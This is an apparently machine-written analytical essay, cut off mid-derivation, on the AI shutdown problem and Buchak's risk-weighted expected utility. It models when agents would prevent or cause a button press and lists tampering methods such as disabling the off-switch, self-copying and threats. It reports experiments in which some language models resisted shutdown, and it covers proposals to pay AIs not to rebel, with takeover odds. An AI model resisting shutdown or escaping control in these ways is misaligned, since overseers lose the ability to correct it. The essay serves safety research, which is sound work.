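# Risk-weighted expected utility and the incentive to tamper with a shutdown button

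## The shutdown problem and risk-weighted expected utility

The shutdown problem in AI safety is the problem of designing a capable artificial agent that shuts down when people press its shutdown button, leaves the decision to press it to them, and otherwise works competently. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed it, most fully in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, as a rival to the standard theory, on which a rational agent maximizes expected utility (EU), the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. An REU maximizer may give a gamble's worse outcomes more or less weight than their probabilities alone would.

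Work on the shutdown problem and work on risk-weighted expected utility have had little to do with each other. Early formal work on shutdown assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) mentions Buchak among those who challenge the standard axioms but does not pursue the challenge. Yet an agent with a shutdown button faces a gamble, because people may or may not press the button. The agent will usually prefer one outcome, and a capable agent can shift the odds, so one might expect its attitude to risk to affect what it does.

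### The agent and its button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues stated the shutdown problem formally in *Corrigibility* (2015). They chose the button as a small model of their wider concern, corrigibility, which is a disposition to tolerate or help with outside correction, and not because they expected engineers to fit literal buttons to advanced systems. Their agent maximizes expected utility. It acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers need to combine a utility function for normal work and one that rewards shutting down into a single function with the right incentives. After a press, the agent should shut down. Before that, it should have no reason to prevent or cause a press. Any further agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands, and it should otherwise do its normal work.

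The ban on causing a press is meant to prevent an agent from doing harm to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't reach the button itself may, if it values shutdown enough, do deliberate damage so that its programmers press the button. Thorstad drops this requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The two positions are compatible if one separates asking for shutdown from provoking it, but the bare model can't make that distinction because anything that raises the chance of a press counts as causing one.

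Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, reduces the setting to one choice among three options:

- Leave: the agent does not touch the button. Its probability that somebody presses the button is g.
- Prevent: the agent tries to stop a press, and the press probability falls to some f below g.
- Cause: the agent tries to get the button pressed, and the press probability rises to some h above g.

The agent can Prevent a press in many ways, such as disabling the off-switch, blocking access to the power supply, copying itself to a new server, or making promises or threats. Prevent and Cause both count as tampering. The three probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong about the humans. The agent's choice changes only how likely a press is, not what happens if the button is or isn't pressed.

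Why an EU maximizer tampers takes only a few lines to show. Write k for the utility the agent expects if it keeps running and s for the utility it expects if it shuts down. With press probability q, its expected utility is

q·s + (1 − q)·k = k − q(k − s).

The press probability q appears once, multiplied by the gap between the two branches. Lowering q therefore raises expected utility if running is worth more than shutdown, so the agent chooses Prevent; if shutdown is worth more, raising q does, and the agent chooses Cause. With k = 10, s = 4 and press probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for Prevent, Leave and Cause, the three options are worth 9.4, 7 and 4.6. The agent is indifferent among the three only when k and s are equal, and it never strictly prefers Leave.

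Tampering usually involves some loss, so an agent may leave the button alone even if it doesn't value shutdown and normal work exactly equally. Soares and colleagues model this loss by letting the manipulative action reduce the value of the outcome in which the button isn't pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the probability of a press under Leave is 0.5, and tampering shifts that probability by 0.4 in either direction but reduces the value of normal work by 1. By their formula, Prevent beats Leave if shutdown is worth less than 7.75, and Cause beats Leave if shutdown is worth more than 10.25. Between those values, the agent leaves the button alone. This range narrows as the loss from tampering shrinks, and with no loss it closes to the single value 10. A designer who relies on this range is therefore relying on the agent never finding a way to tamper that involves little loss.

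Thornley then proves theorems with similar conclusions for a wider class of agents than EU maximizers. Thorstad's main objection to the first theorem is that its setting leaves out the humans' side of the exchange. If people ask an agent to shut down, their request is evidence that continuing to run may go badly, so an agent that takes the request seriously will revise k and s before it chooses. This is a fair point about which values to use for k and s, but it doesn't change what an EU maximizer does given those values.

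Tests on language models provide some evidence of the problem, though less than the headline figures suggest. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems and told them partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to comply (by continuing to ask for the next problem) removed the resistance altogether. So some models did work around a shutdown that interrupted their task, but unclear instructions explain a good part of this behaviour. The tests don't show whether any model was comparing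 the values of two branches.

### From expected utility to risk-weighted expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change any preference, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. In decision theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state, or way the world might turn out. An agent with probabilities for those states can treat the act as a lottery.

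Expected utility is usually calculated by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. An equivalent method makes Buchak's change easier to see. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is guaranteed at least that much. Then, for each next-better outcome, it adds the increase in utility times the probability of getting an outcome at least that good. If the worse of two outcomes has utility u₁, and the better has utility u₂ and probability p, the expected utility is u₁ + p(u₂ − u₁).

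In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that nothing in the idea of taking suitable means to one's ends requires the weight on the possible gain to be exactly p. Two agents can agree about how good the outcomes are and how likely they are, and still disagree about how much a mere chance of the better one should count. So Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function. It takes a probability and returns a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it increases as the probability does. For any number of outcomes, put the utilities in order from worst to best, u₁ up to uₙ, and write Pᵢ for the probability of getting outcome i or something better. Then

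REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility again.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak considers a gamble whose outcomes have utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, for an agent with risk function r(p) = p². The agent is sure of at least 3. It has a 0.7 chance of getting at least 5, so the step from 3 to 5 contributes 0.7² × 2 = 0.98. It has a 0.4 chance of getting 6, so the step from 5 to 6 contributes 0.4² × 1 = 0.16. The total is 3 + 0.98 + 0.16 = 4.14. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities and probabilities values the gamble at 4.8.

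Regrouping the sum gives each outcome its own weight. The worst outcome gets 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, the middle one gets 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33, and the best one gets 0.16. The table compares these weights with those for a second risk function, the square root of p.

| Outcome | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weight if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility 3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.163 |
| Utility 5 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.204 |
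| Utility 6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.632 |
| Value of the gamble | 4.80 (EU) | 4.14 | 5.31 |

The first two outcomes are equally likely, but with r(p) = p² the worse one gets 1.5 times the weight of the better one. An outcome's weight depends on its rank in the gamble as well as its probability. This dependence on rank produces nearly all of REU's distinctive features.

The function p² is strictly convex, so its curve bends upward and lies below the line r(p) = p between 0 and 1. An agent with a strictly convex r is risk-avoidant. It weights gains that it will get only in luckier states by less than their probability, which gives worse outcomes more influence on its choices. An agent with a strictly concave r, such as the square root, is risk-inclined and weights those gains by more than their probability. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, calls the concave function "risk-averse"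 and the convex one "risk-seeking", which is the reverse of what the formula implies.

Risk avoidance is different from pessimism. In Buchak's example, the agent believes that the worst outcome has probability 0.3 and would bet accordingly, but it gives that outcome a weight of 0.51. This weight is not a belief, and Buchak denies that it is a desire. She takes the risk function r to describe how an agent goes about satisfying its desires as a whole, for instance by guaranteeing a decent outcome or by keeping open the chance of an excellent one. Two agents can therefore assign the same probabilities to the shutdown button being pressed and the same utilities to every outcome, and still differ in r.

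Whatever the shape of r, an REU maximizer always prefers a gamble to any other that it stochastically dominates. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it offers at least as high a probability of reaching that level, and for some level a higher one. Suppose we list all the utility levels that occur in either gamble, from lowest to highest. The REU of each gamble equals the lowest level on the list plus, for each step up, the size of the step times r of that gamble's probability of reaching it. The steps are the same for both gambles, so only the probabilities differ. Because r is increasing, every step gets at least as much weight in the dominating gamble, and some step gets more, so its REU is higher. In the three-outcome example, moving 0.1 of probability from the worst outcome to the best raises the REU from 4.14 to 4.53.

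This argument requires r to be strictly increasing. If r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, the agent considers only the worst outcome. This rule, called maximin, treats a 10% chance of 10 and a 90% chance of 10 as equally good if the alternative in both is 0. The opposite extreme, maximax, evaluates gambles only by their best outcome, so it also treats these two as equally good.

The formula predates Buchak's theory. The economist John Quiggin published it in 1982 as anticipated utility, and it belongs to a family of "rank-dependent" theories, in which an outcome's weight depends partly on its rank. Quiggin took the probabilities as given. The related Choquet expected utility theory assigns weights directly to events and doesn't represent the agent's degrees of belief separately. Buchak's theory represents belief and risk attitude separately, and she offers it as an account of what rational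 agents may do, whereas most rank-dependent theories are used to describe what people actually do.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, also extends the theory by letting the weights run over any interval of real numbers. Finite intervals add nothing new, but infinite ones allow an agent to put the worst outcome (or the best) ahead of everything else without ignoring the rest. For example, one of Easwaran's functions, −log(1 − p), grows without limit as p approaches 1. This gives the worst outcome infinite weight, so an agent comparing two gambles looks at their worst outcomes first. In the pair that maximin could not separate, the worst outcomes are equal, so the agent compares the weighted gains above them, which are about 1.05 for the 10% chance and 23 for the 90% chance. It picks the dominating gamble, which shows that even an infinitely cautious agent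 can still take probabilities into account.

### Two reasons to decline the same bet

Economists generally call people risk-averse if they choose a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. People can choose this way for two different reasons, and only one of them requires REU to model.

In Buchak's example, Alice and Bob both prefer $50 for certain to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Money has diminishing marginal utility for her, so her utility function is concave, and she takes the sure $50 by maximizing expected utility. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather guarantee himself something than risk ending with nothing. A convex risk function r represents this preference.

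Alice and Bob can even agree on the price of the coin flip. If Alice's utility for x dollars is 10√x, the flip has an expected utility of 50, which is her utility for $25. If Bob's utility is the number of dollars and his risk function is p², the flip is worth 0.25 × 100 to him, which is also $25. Someone who saw only how they buy and sell this coin flip could not tell them apart.

The standard theory has to treat both as cases of concave utility, because it can represent them only through the shape of the utility function. This invites mistakes in both directions. *What is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2016) retells Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a favourite book and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk averse, but the gambler replies that he has trained himself not to be and that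 he has no use for a second copy.

The difference is clearer when the stakes are larger. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that an EU maximizer who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, at every level of wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anybody has preferences like that. Bob turns down the small bet at every level of wealth, since its value to him is −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, but he accepts the large one if the possible gain exceeds $3,000. A convex r can therefore explain an agent's caution over small sums without implying absurd caution over large ones.

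Designers of AI agents have taken an interest in both kinds of risk aversion. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask what attitudes to risk such agents should have. They focus on the wish to avoid the worst outcomes and do not favour building it into the utility function. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for the other kind. It proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice and Bob would both make that choice, so a developer who successfully trained an agent to make this one choice would not yet know whether the agent was like Alice or like Bob.

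Not everyone agrees that an agent's attitudes to risk need their own function. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that Alice and Bob differ but think it wrong to separate attitudes to risk entirely from desires. They would let an agent have desires about chances as well as about money or books. Richard Pettigrew describes outcomes so finely that an REU maximizer comes out as an EU maximizer with unusual utilities. Buchak replies that those utilities no longer track anything recognisable in the agent, since merely shifting the original scale can change even their order. This dispute matters little for the button. Pettigrew's redescription is meant to preserve the agent's preferences, so the agent does the same thing to its button under either description.

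### The Sure-Thing Principle

Bob's preferences violate the Sure-Thing Principle, an axiom of the standard theory. It holds that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, replacing that outcome with another shared one should not change the preference between the acts. The corresponding axiom for lotteries is Independence, which Thorstad notes that Buchak challenges.

REU can violate the principle, as an example with two tosses of a fair coin shows. An agent chooses between a steady act and a gamble. If the first toss lands heads, both acts pay the same amount, x. If it lands tails, the steady act pays $20 and the gamble's payoff depends on the second toss.

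| | First toss heads (probability 1/2) | Tails, then heads (1/4) | Tails, then tails (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | x | $20 | $20 |
| Gamble | x | $100 | $0 |

When x is $20, the steady act guarantees Bob $20. The gamble has a worst outcome of $0, a three-quarters chance of at least $20 and a one-quarter chance of $100, so he values it at 0.5625 × 20 + 0.0625 × 80 = 16.25 and chooses the steady act. When x is $0, the steady act gives an even chance of $20, which he values at 0.25 × 20 = 5. The gamble gives a one-quarter chance of $100, which he values at 0.0625 × 100 = 6.25, so he chooses the gamble. His choice changes even though the two cases differ only in x, the payoff in a state where both acts pay the same.

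Bob can explain his switch. In the first case the steady act gives him a guarantee, and the gamble would take it away. In the second he might end with nothing whichever act he picks, so he has no guarantee to protect. Alice does not switch, which makes this the first pair of choices to separate her from Bob. Whatever x is, it adds the same expected utility to both acts, and she prefers the gamble in both cases because it beats the steady act by 25 to 22.4 on the part that differs.

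The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and write m for the ratio of the utility of $5 million to that of $1 million. For an EU maximizer, the first preference requires m to be above 1.1 and the second requires it to be below 1.1, so no utility function yields both. With r(p) = p², the first requires m to be above 1.21 and the second requires it to be below 2.99, so an agent whose m lies between those values has both preferences. Bob's utility is linear in dollars, so his m is 5 and he takes the riskier option both times. With this convex risk function, an agent also needs some diminishing marginal utility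 to make the common choices.

Buchak considers preferences like these reasonable and gives up the principle. Critics consider the principle part of what rationality means, and Briggs further objects that agents who violate it can end up following plans that do worse than some alternative in every possible state. The coin example illustrates the change in preference behind this objection. With x at $20, Bob prefers the steady act before the first coin lands. Once it has landed tails, he has a choice between $20 and a coin flip worth $25 to him, and he prefers the flip.

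The same reversal means that an REU maximizer cannot in general value part of a gamble by itself and then insert that value into the whole, as an EU maximizer can. The second-toss gamble is worth $25 to Bob on its own. Replacing it with $25 would make the whole gamble an even chance of $20 or $25, with a value of 20 + 0.25 × 5 = 21.25, which is more than the steady act is worth. The correct value is 16.25, which is less. The two branches of the shutdown problem, running and shutdown, are parts of a gamble in the same sense. An EU maximizer needs only one number for each branch, even if that number is an average over many ways things could go. For an REU maximizer, those two numbers are sure to be enough only when the agent knows exactly what each branch is worth.

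## When the agent knows what running and shutdown are each worth

Suppose an agent is certain that running is worth 100 and that shutdown is worth 0. Each of its options is then a gamble between the same two outcomes, and the options differ only in the press probability q. The agent is sure of at least 0 and has a 1 − q chance of gaining another 100, so the value of an option is

REU = 0 + r(1 − q) × 100.

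Since r is increasing, a lower press probability q always means a higher value. Prevent has the lowest q and Cause the highest, so the agent prefers Prevent to Leave and Leave to Cause. With press probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, an EU maximizer values Prevent, Leave and Cause at 90, 50 and 10. With r(p) = p² the values are 81, 25 and 1, and with r(p) = √p they are about 95, 71 and 32. If shutdown is the better outcome, the value of an option becomes 100 × r(q), and all of these agents choose Cause.

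In this simplest case, the agent's attitude to risk can strengthen or weaken the incentive to tamper but can't remove or reverse it, because the option the agent chooses stochastically dominates the other two.

An r that is flat somewhere would be an exception, but Buchak assumes that r is strictly increasing, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains. Dropping that assumption wouldn't help a designer much. A maximin agent, which looks only at the worst outcome, is indifferent among the three options as long as each leaves some chance of a press. But if Prevent removes that chance altogether, the agent prefers Prevent to the other two, and would give up almost everything it stands to gain from running in order to choose it.

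### What the agent would pay to tamper

The stronger the incentive, the larger the loss the agent will accept to tamper. Suppose Prevent lowers the agent's utility by c whether or not people then press the button, for example because the agent has to give up some work beforehand. Thornley proves that agents that meet certain conditions and are even minimally patient are willing, in some cases, to do worse at one step to influence the button at a later one.

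With this cost, Prevent leads to 100 − c if the agent keeps running and to −c if it shuts down, so its value is 100 × r(1 − f) − c. Leave is worth 100 × r(1 − g). The agent therefore chooses Prevent as long as c is less than

100 × [r(1 − f) − r(1 − g)].

For an EU maximizer this limit is 100 × (g − f), so it depends only on the size of the cut in the press probability. For an agent with r(p) = p², factorising the difference of two squares gives a limit of (2 − f − g) times the EU maximizer's. That factor is above 1 when f + g < 1 and below 1 when f + g > 1. For r(p) = √p, the limit is the EU maximizer's divided by √(1 − f) + √(1 − g). The table gives each agent's limit for several cuts.

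| Cut in press probability | EU | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0 | 10 | 19 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 10 | 11 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 13.1 |
| 1 to 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 31.6 |
| 0.9 to 0 | 90 | 99 | 68.4 |

A risk-avoidant agent will always give up more than an EU maximizer to remove the chance of a press completely. Because its r is convex, the agent values Leave at less than Leave's expected utility when a press is possible but not certain. Complete removal replaces that gamble with a certainty, which both agents value equally, so the risk-avoidant agent gains more from it.

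Partial removal is different because the agent still faces a gamble afterwards, and the worst outcome, being shut down after giving up c, is worse than before. A risk-avoidant agent gives that outcome extra weight. When the press probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, the outcome is still very likely, and the agent with r(p) = p² will give up at most 3 for the improvement. Going from a certain press to no chance of one is worth 100 to every agent here, so an agent that would give up more than an EU agent for the last tenth must give up less than an EU agent somewhere earlier.

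Economists have found a similar ambiguity for expected utility maximizers who are risk-averse in the ordinary sense of having concave utility. In *The Value of Risk Reduction*, Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt explain that a more risk-averse person won't necessarily pay more to make a bad event less likely, because paying leaves them even worse off if the event still happens.

Operators presumably don't expect to press the button often, so the top row of the table is probably the most relevant, and there risk avoidance strengthens the incentive to tamper. If the probability of a press is 0.01, an EU maximizer would give up 1 unit of utility to remove that chance, while the agent with r(p) = p² would give up 1.99, almost twice as much.

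Human attitudes to risk would make the difference larger still. *Willingness to pay for reductions in health risks when probabilities are distorted* (Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2006) derives the corresponding formula for people who pay to lower their chance of illness, again assuming that they pay whether or not they fall ill. The amount they will pay for a small reduction in risk depends on the slope of the weighting function, which takes the place of r. Studies of human choice usually find that this function is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between, so it is neither convex nor concave throughout. Using estimates from the health domain, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt calculate that weighting raises what people will pay when the initial risk is below 15%. At an initial risk of 0.5%, the slope is about 3.8, though they advise caution about that figure because the experiments behind the estimates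 didn't use probabilities so small. An agent with that risk function and a 0.5% press probability would give up nearly four times as much as an EU maximizer for a slight reduction.

A function like this also makes complete removal much more attractive than near-complete removal. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky report survey data on "probabilistic insurance", a policy with a small chance that the insurer won't pay. People demanded a premium reduction of more than 20% to accept a 1% chance of default, where expected utility theory would predict roughly 1%. Squaring the probabilities doesn't produce this pattern. If an attempt to disable the button fails 1% of the time, the press probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001 instead of 0, and the agent with r(p) = p² will give up 18.8 instead of 19. This reduction of about 1% is much like an EU maximizer's. Matching the survey answers requires a function that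 is far steeper close to certainty.

All of these prices assume that the agent bears the cost in both branches. The cost may instead fall only on an agent that keeps running, as in the model of Soares and colleagues. Prevent is then worth (100 − c) × r(1 − f), and the most the agent would pay becomes

100 × [1 − r(1 − g) / r(1 − f)].

For the cut from 0.9 to 0.8, this gives 50 for an EU maximizer, 75 with r(p) = p² and 29 with r(p) = √p, so the order has reversed. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance of running doubles the weight on running for an EU maximizer but quadruples it for the agent that squares probabilities, and giving something up no longer makes that agent's worst outcome worse. The same argument works for any strictly convex r, because r(p)/p rises with p. When a shut-down agent has nothing further to lose, a risk-avoidant one therefore gives up more than an EU maximizer for every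 cut, partial or complete. *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1993) reports a related result for people with rank-dependent preferences. Limited liability, which caps what they can lose, can remove some of the ambiguities about how much they spend on making a loss less likely.

### Costly tampering and risky tampering

Whether risk avoidance encourages an agent to tamper with the shutdown button depends on which option is the safe one, although the cases so far have mostly suggested that it does. The example here uses a single pair of prospects, 85 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0.

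| | Sure 85 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 85 | 90 | Gamble |
| r(p) = p² | 85 | 81 | Sure 85 |
| r(p) = √p | 85 | 94.9 | Gamble |

In one version of the story, the agent can permanently disable the button by giving up 15, which leaves it with a certain 85. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 10% chance that people press it. Only the risk-avoidant agent tampers. This agrees with the table, where an EU maximizer would give up at most 10 to remove a 10% chance of a press, while the agent with r(p) = p² would give up as much as 19.

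In the other version, leaving the button alone is the safe option. Suppose the agent has nearly finished a long task, and its operators will certainly shut it down at the end of the day. An orderly shutdown preserves the work, which is worth 85. The agent could disable the button and finish the task for the full 100, but there is a 10% chance that the operators notice, shut it down at once and throw the work away. Now the EU maximizer and the risk-inclined agent tamper with the button, and only the risk-avoidant agent leaves it alone.

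The same thresholds apply to both versions. An agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between the sure 85 and the gamble when the chance of ending with 0 is 7.8%. The threshold is 15% for an EU maximizer and about 28% for an agent with r(p) = √p. If tampering gives the sure 85, each agent tampers when the press probability it would otherwise face is above its threshold. If tampering is the gamble, each agent tampers when the chance of failure is below its threshold. Making an agent more risk-avoidant lowers its threshold, so it tampers more readily when tampering is the safe option and less readily when tampering is the gamble.

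In the second situation, the orderly shutdown deters the risk-avoidant agent only because it is worth much more than the shutdown that follows a failed attempt. The risk of getting caught, which is present in most real attempts to disable a button, would not be enough by itself. If the operators respond to an attempt by pressing the button, the agent has already counted that possibility in f, the probability of a press under Prevent. As long as f is still below g, and running and shutdown are each worth the same whichever way the agent arrives at them, every REU maximizer tampers.

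### Paying AI systems not to rebel

A developer could create such a difference deliberately by giving the agent something valuable that it loses if it misbehaves. Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed this in June 2026 in work for Forethought. They consider rebellion in general, meaning a misaligned AI's attempt to escape human control and seize resources, which would obviously include disabling a shutdown button. An AI that expects people to modify it or shut it down as soon as it pursues its own goals has little to lose by rebelling. They suggest paying AI systems for their service and letting them spend the money as they like, with some vetting, so that an AI that rebels and fails loses its income.

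However, the compensation would have to be very large. Suppose an AI's utility is linear in resources, and it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. An EU maximizer values rebellion at half the universe, so even guaranteed compensation would have to exceed that. For a risk-avoidant agent with r(p) = p², the weight on success is 0.25, so the compensation must exceed a quarter of the universe. For a risk-inclined agent with r(p) = √p, it must exceed about 71%.

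A quarter of the universe is still a hopeless price, and Thornley and MacAskill avoid it by changing the utility function. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which makes an agent's choices among gambles in dollars independent of how rich it already is. In their running example the utility of wealth w, in dollars, is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This can never exceed 1, however large w becomes, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth at most 0.5. They also suppose that the AI is only 51% confident that people will pay what they promised. An offer of x dollars is then good enough if

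0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. They round this to about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, it amounts to a wage of roughly ten cents a day.

A convex risk function lowers the required payment far less than the bounded utility function does. Most of its advantage disappears with the 51% chance, because both options are now gambles. Under linear utility, the agent requires r(0.5)/r(0.51) of the universe, which is 98% for an EU maximizer, 96% with r(p) = p² and 99% with r(p) = √p. Even an agent with r(p) = p¹⁰⁰ would require about 14%. With the bounded utility function, the risk function makes only a modest difference. The price is about $325 with r(p) = p² and $462 with r(p) = √p, against $393 for EU.

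A deal is possible only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful systems may not think so. They hope that deals with earlier, weaker systems would pay for safety research and reveal misalignment before such systems exist. The scheme can also fail if the AI is too risk-averse. Their example AI, which has a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10, but an AI with a coefficient above about 0.07 would choose to steal the $10.

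In an online discussion of the Forethought proposal, one commenter questioned whether developers should want cautious AI systems at all. The commenter suggested that risk-seeking AIs might be preferable because they would make takeover attempts that probably fail, and a failed attempt is more convincing evidence of danger than anything people could learn through a deal. In the button example, the agent with r(p) = √p would attempt the risky tampering despite a 25% chance of failure, whereas the agent with r(p) = p² waits until its chance of success is above 92%, so its operators would rarely catch it. Thornley replied that baiting an AI into rebellion means accepting a real chance that it succeeds, and that a paid AI could provide evidence of its misalignment without that danger. The commenter still thought a failed takeover would provide much stronger evidence, but on balance preferred risk-averse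 AIs to risk-neutral ones. The same preference seems right for the button, unless the operators can contain the attempts that succeed.

Early experiments suggest that developers can train the proposed preferences into language models, at least in part. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), trained small models on low-stakes gambles and then tested them on gambles with astronomical stakes. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2.45% of the time before training and about 65% of the time after fine-tuning on worked examples. This is a large change, but the model still turned down the safe option about a third of the time, which is too often to trust it with a real opportunity to take over.

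In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse disposition in a short written constitution and trained models to behave as if they could always see it. On two of their four models, this carried over to unfamiliar kinds of decision better than training on the benchmark's own questions did. But their largest Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to check that it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

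One benchmark question shows how far the target is from a moderately convex r. The AI has $70,000 and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, it loses everything. The CARA agent chooses the first gamble. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² values the gambles at about $2,500 and $514,000, so it would choose the second, as would a risk-neutral agent.

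### Why the proposal uses concave utility

Thornley and MacAskill considered rank-dependent theories, citing Quiggin and Buchak, but chose CARA instead. They list four advantages of CARA over other kinds of risk aversion, though these are not equally strong objections to a convex r.

One advantage is that utility has a ceiling. If an agent's utility has no upper limit, some prize is always large enough to make it rebel, however small its chance of success and however generous the offer. This is a strong reason to avoid linear utility but not rank-dependence, since an REU maximizer can also have a bounded utility function.

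Adding the same independent gamble to each of its options never changes a CARA agent's choice. According to Forethought, no other risk-averse agents have this property. It gives CARA two more advantages. The agent doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI already has, what it expects to receive later, or whether it counts its copies' resources as its own. An REU maximizer with linear or CARA utility ignores a fixed addition to its wealth, so it wouldn't grow bolder merely by accumulating money. But an independent gamble in the background can change its choices, and an AI in training might well have some uncertain future income. This makes a convex r harder to train accurately.

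The remaining advantage is what Thornley and MacAskill call reflective stability. They worry that a sophisticated AI might reason its way out of risk aversion, particularly as they admit that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise. They answer that CARA preferences have none of the usual defects that might lead an agent to give them up. A CARA agent maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies the standard axioms and is immune to the usual money pumps, series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that are certain to leave it worse off. If its probabilities are coherent, it is also immune to Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. They say rank-dependent theory breaks the axioms and so lacks this protection. The argument removes some reasons for an AI to revise its preferences, but it doesn't establish that the AI would keep them,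 and a risk-neutral AI would be immune to the same money pumps.

Arguments about the long run give a further reason. Many risk-averse agents would decline a favourable gamble once but accept a long series of such gambles, because the wins and losses tend to even out. An agent that noticed this might start choosing as if it were risk-neutral, and so might a large number of copies that cared about their combined result. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, makes this kind of argument against Buchak's theory. She argues that if rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time, REU makes approximately the same recommendations as expected utility theory. Looser assumptions about choice over time avoid that result but undermine the claim that the theory describes a steady disposition towards risk.

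Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² faces the risky version of the tampering case many times, with independent results, and cares about the total. Over ten occasions, leaving the button alone every time is worth 850, and tampering every time is worth 849.9. Over eleven, the values are 935 and 937. So the agent would leave the button alone if it considered any one occasion by itself, but it prefers a policy of tampering every time when it considers all eleven together.

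A CARA agent doesn't switch in this way. With payoffs in dollars and the utility function from Thornley and MacAskill's example, it values the gamble at about $84.14, slightly less than the sure $85. The values of independent gambles add up for this agent, so it values tampering eleven times at about $926 and still prefers the sure $935.

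## When continued running is a gamble

An agent rarely knows how well its work will go. Suppose it is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database. If it keeps running, it has a 60% chance of finishing the job, which is worth 100, and a 40% chance of corrupting the records, which is worth 0. If people shut it down now, the half it has already moved is safe, which is worth 50 for certain.

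An EU maximizer values running at 60, and an agent with r(p) = √p values it at about 77.5, so both prefer running to shutdown. The agent with r(p) = p² gives the chance of success a weight of only 0.36, so it values running at 36 and prefers shutdown.

A preference for shutdown is no longer enough to make the agent choose Cause, as it was when the agent knew exactly what each branch was worth. Suppose the press probability is 0.1 under Leave, and the agent with r(p) = p² can lower it to 0 with Prevent or raise it with Cause. The agent chooses Prevent if Cause can raise the probability only to 0.3, but chooses Cause if it can raise it to 0.5. In both cases, it prefers shutting down for sure to running for sure.

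### How the agent's REU depends on the press probability

Thornley's model already allows running and shutdown to be lotteries, and tampering only shifts probability from one to the other. Write K(x) for the probability that running gives the agent a utility of at least x, and S(x) for the probability that shutdown does. If the press probability is q, the agent's overall chance of reaching x is

(1 − q)·K(x) + q·S(x).

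If we make the steps in the REU formula very thin, the sum becomes an integral. Let m be the lowest utility that either lottery can yield and M the highest. The agent's REU at press probability q is then

V(q) = m + ∫ r((1 − q)·K(x) + q·S(x)) dx, with x running from m to M.

In the database example only two steps matter. The agent gets at least 50 if people shut it down or if the job succeeds, which has probability 0.6 + 0.4q. It gets 100 only if it keeps running and succeeds, which has probability 0.6 − 0.6q. So

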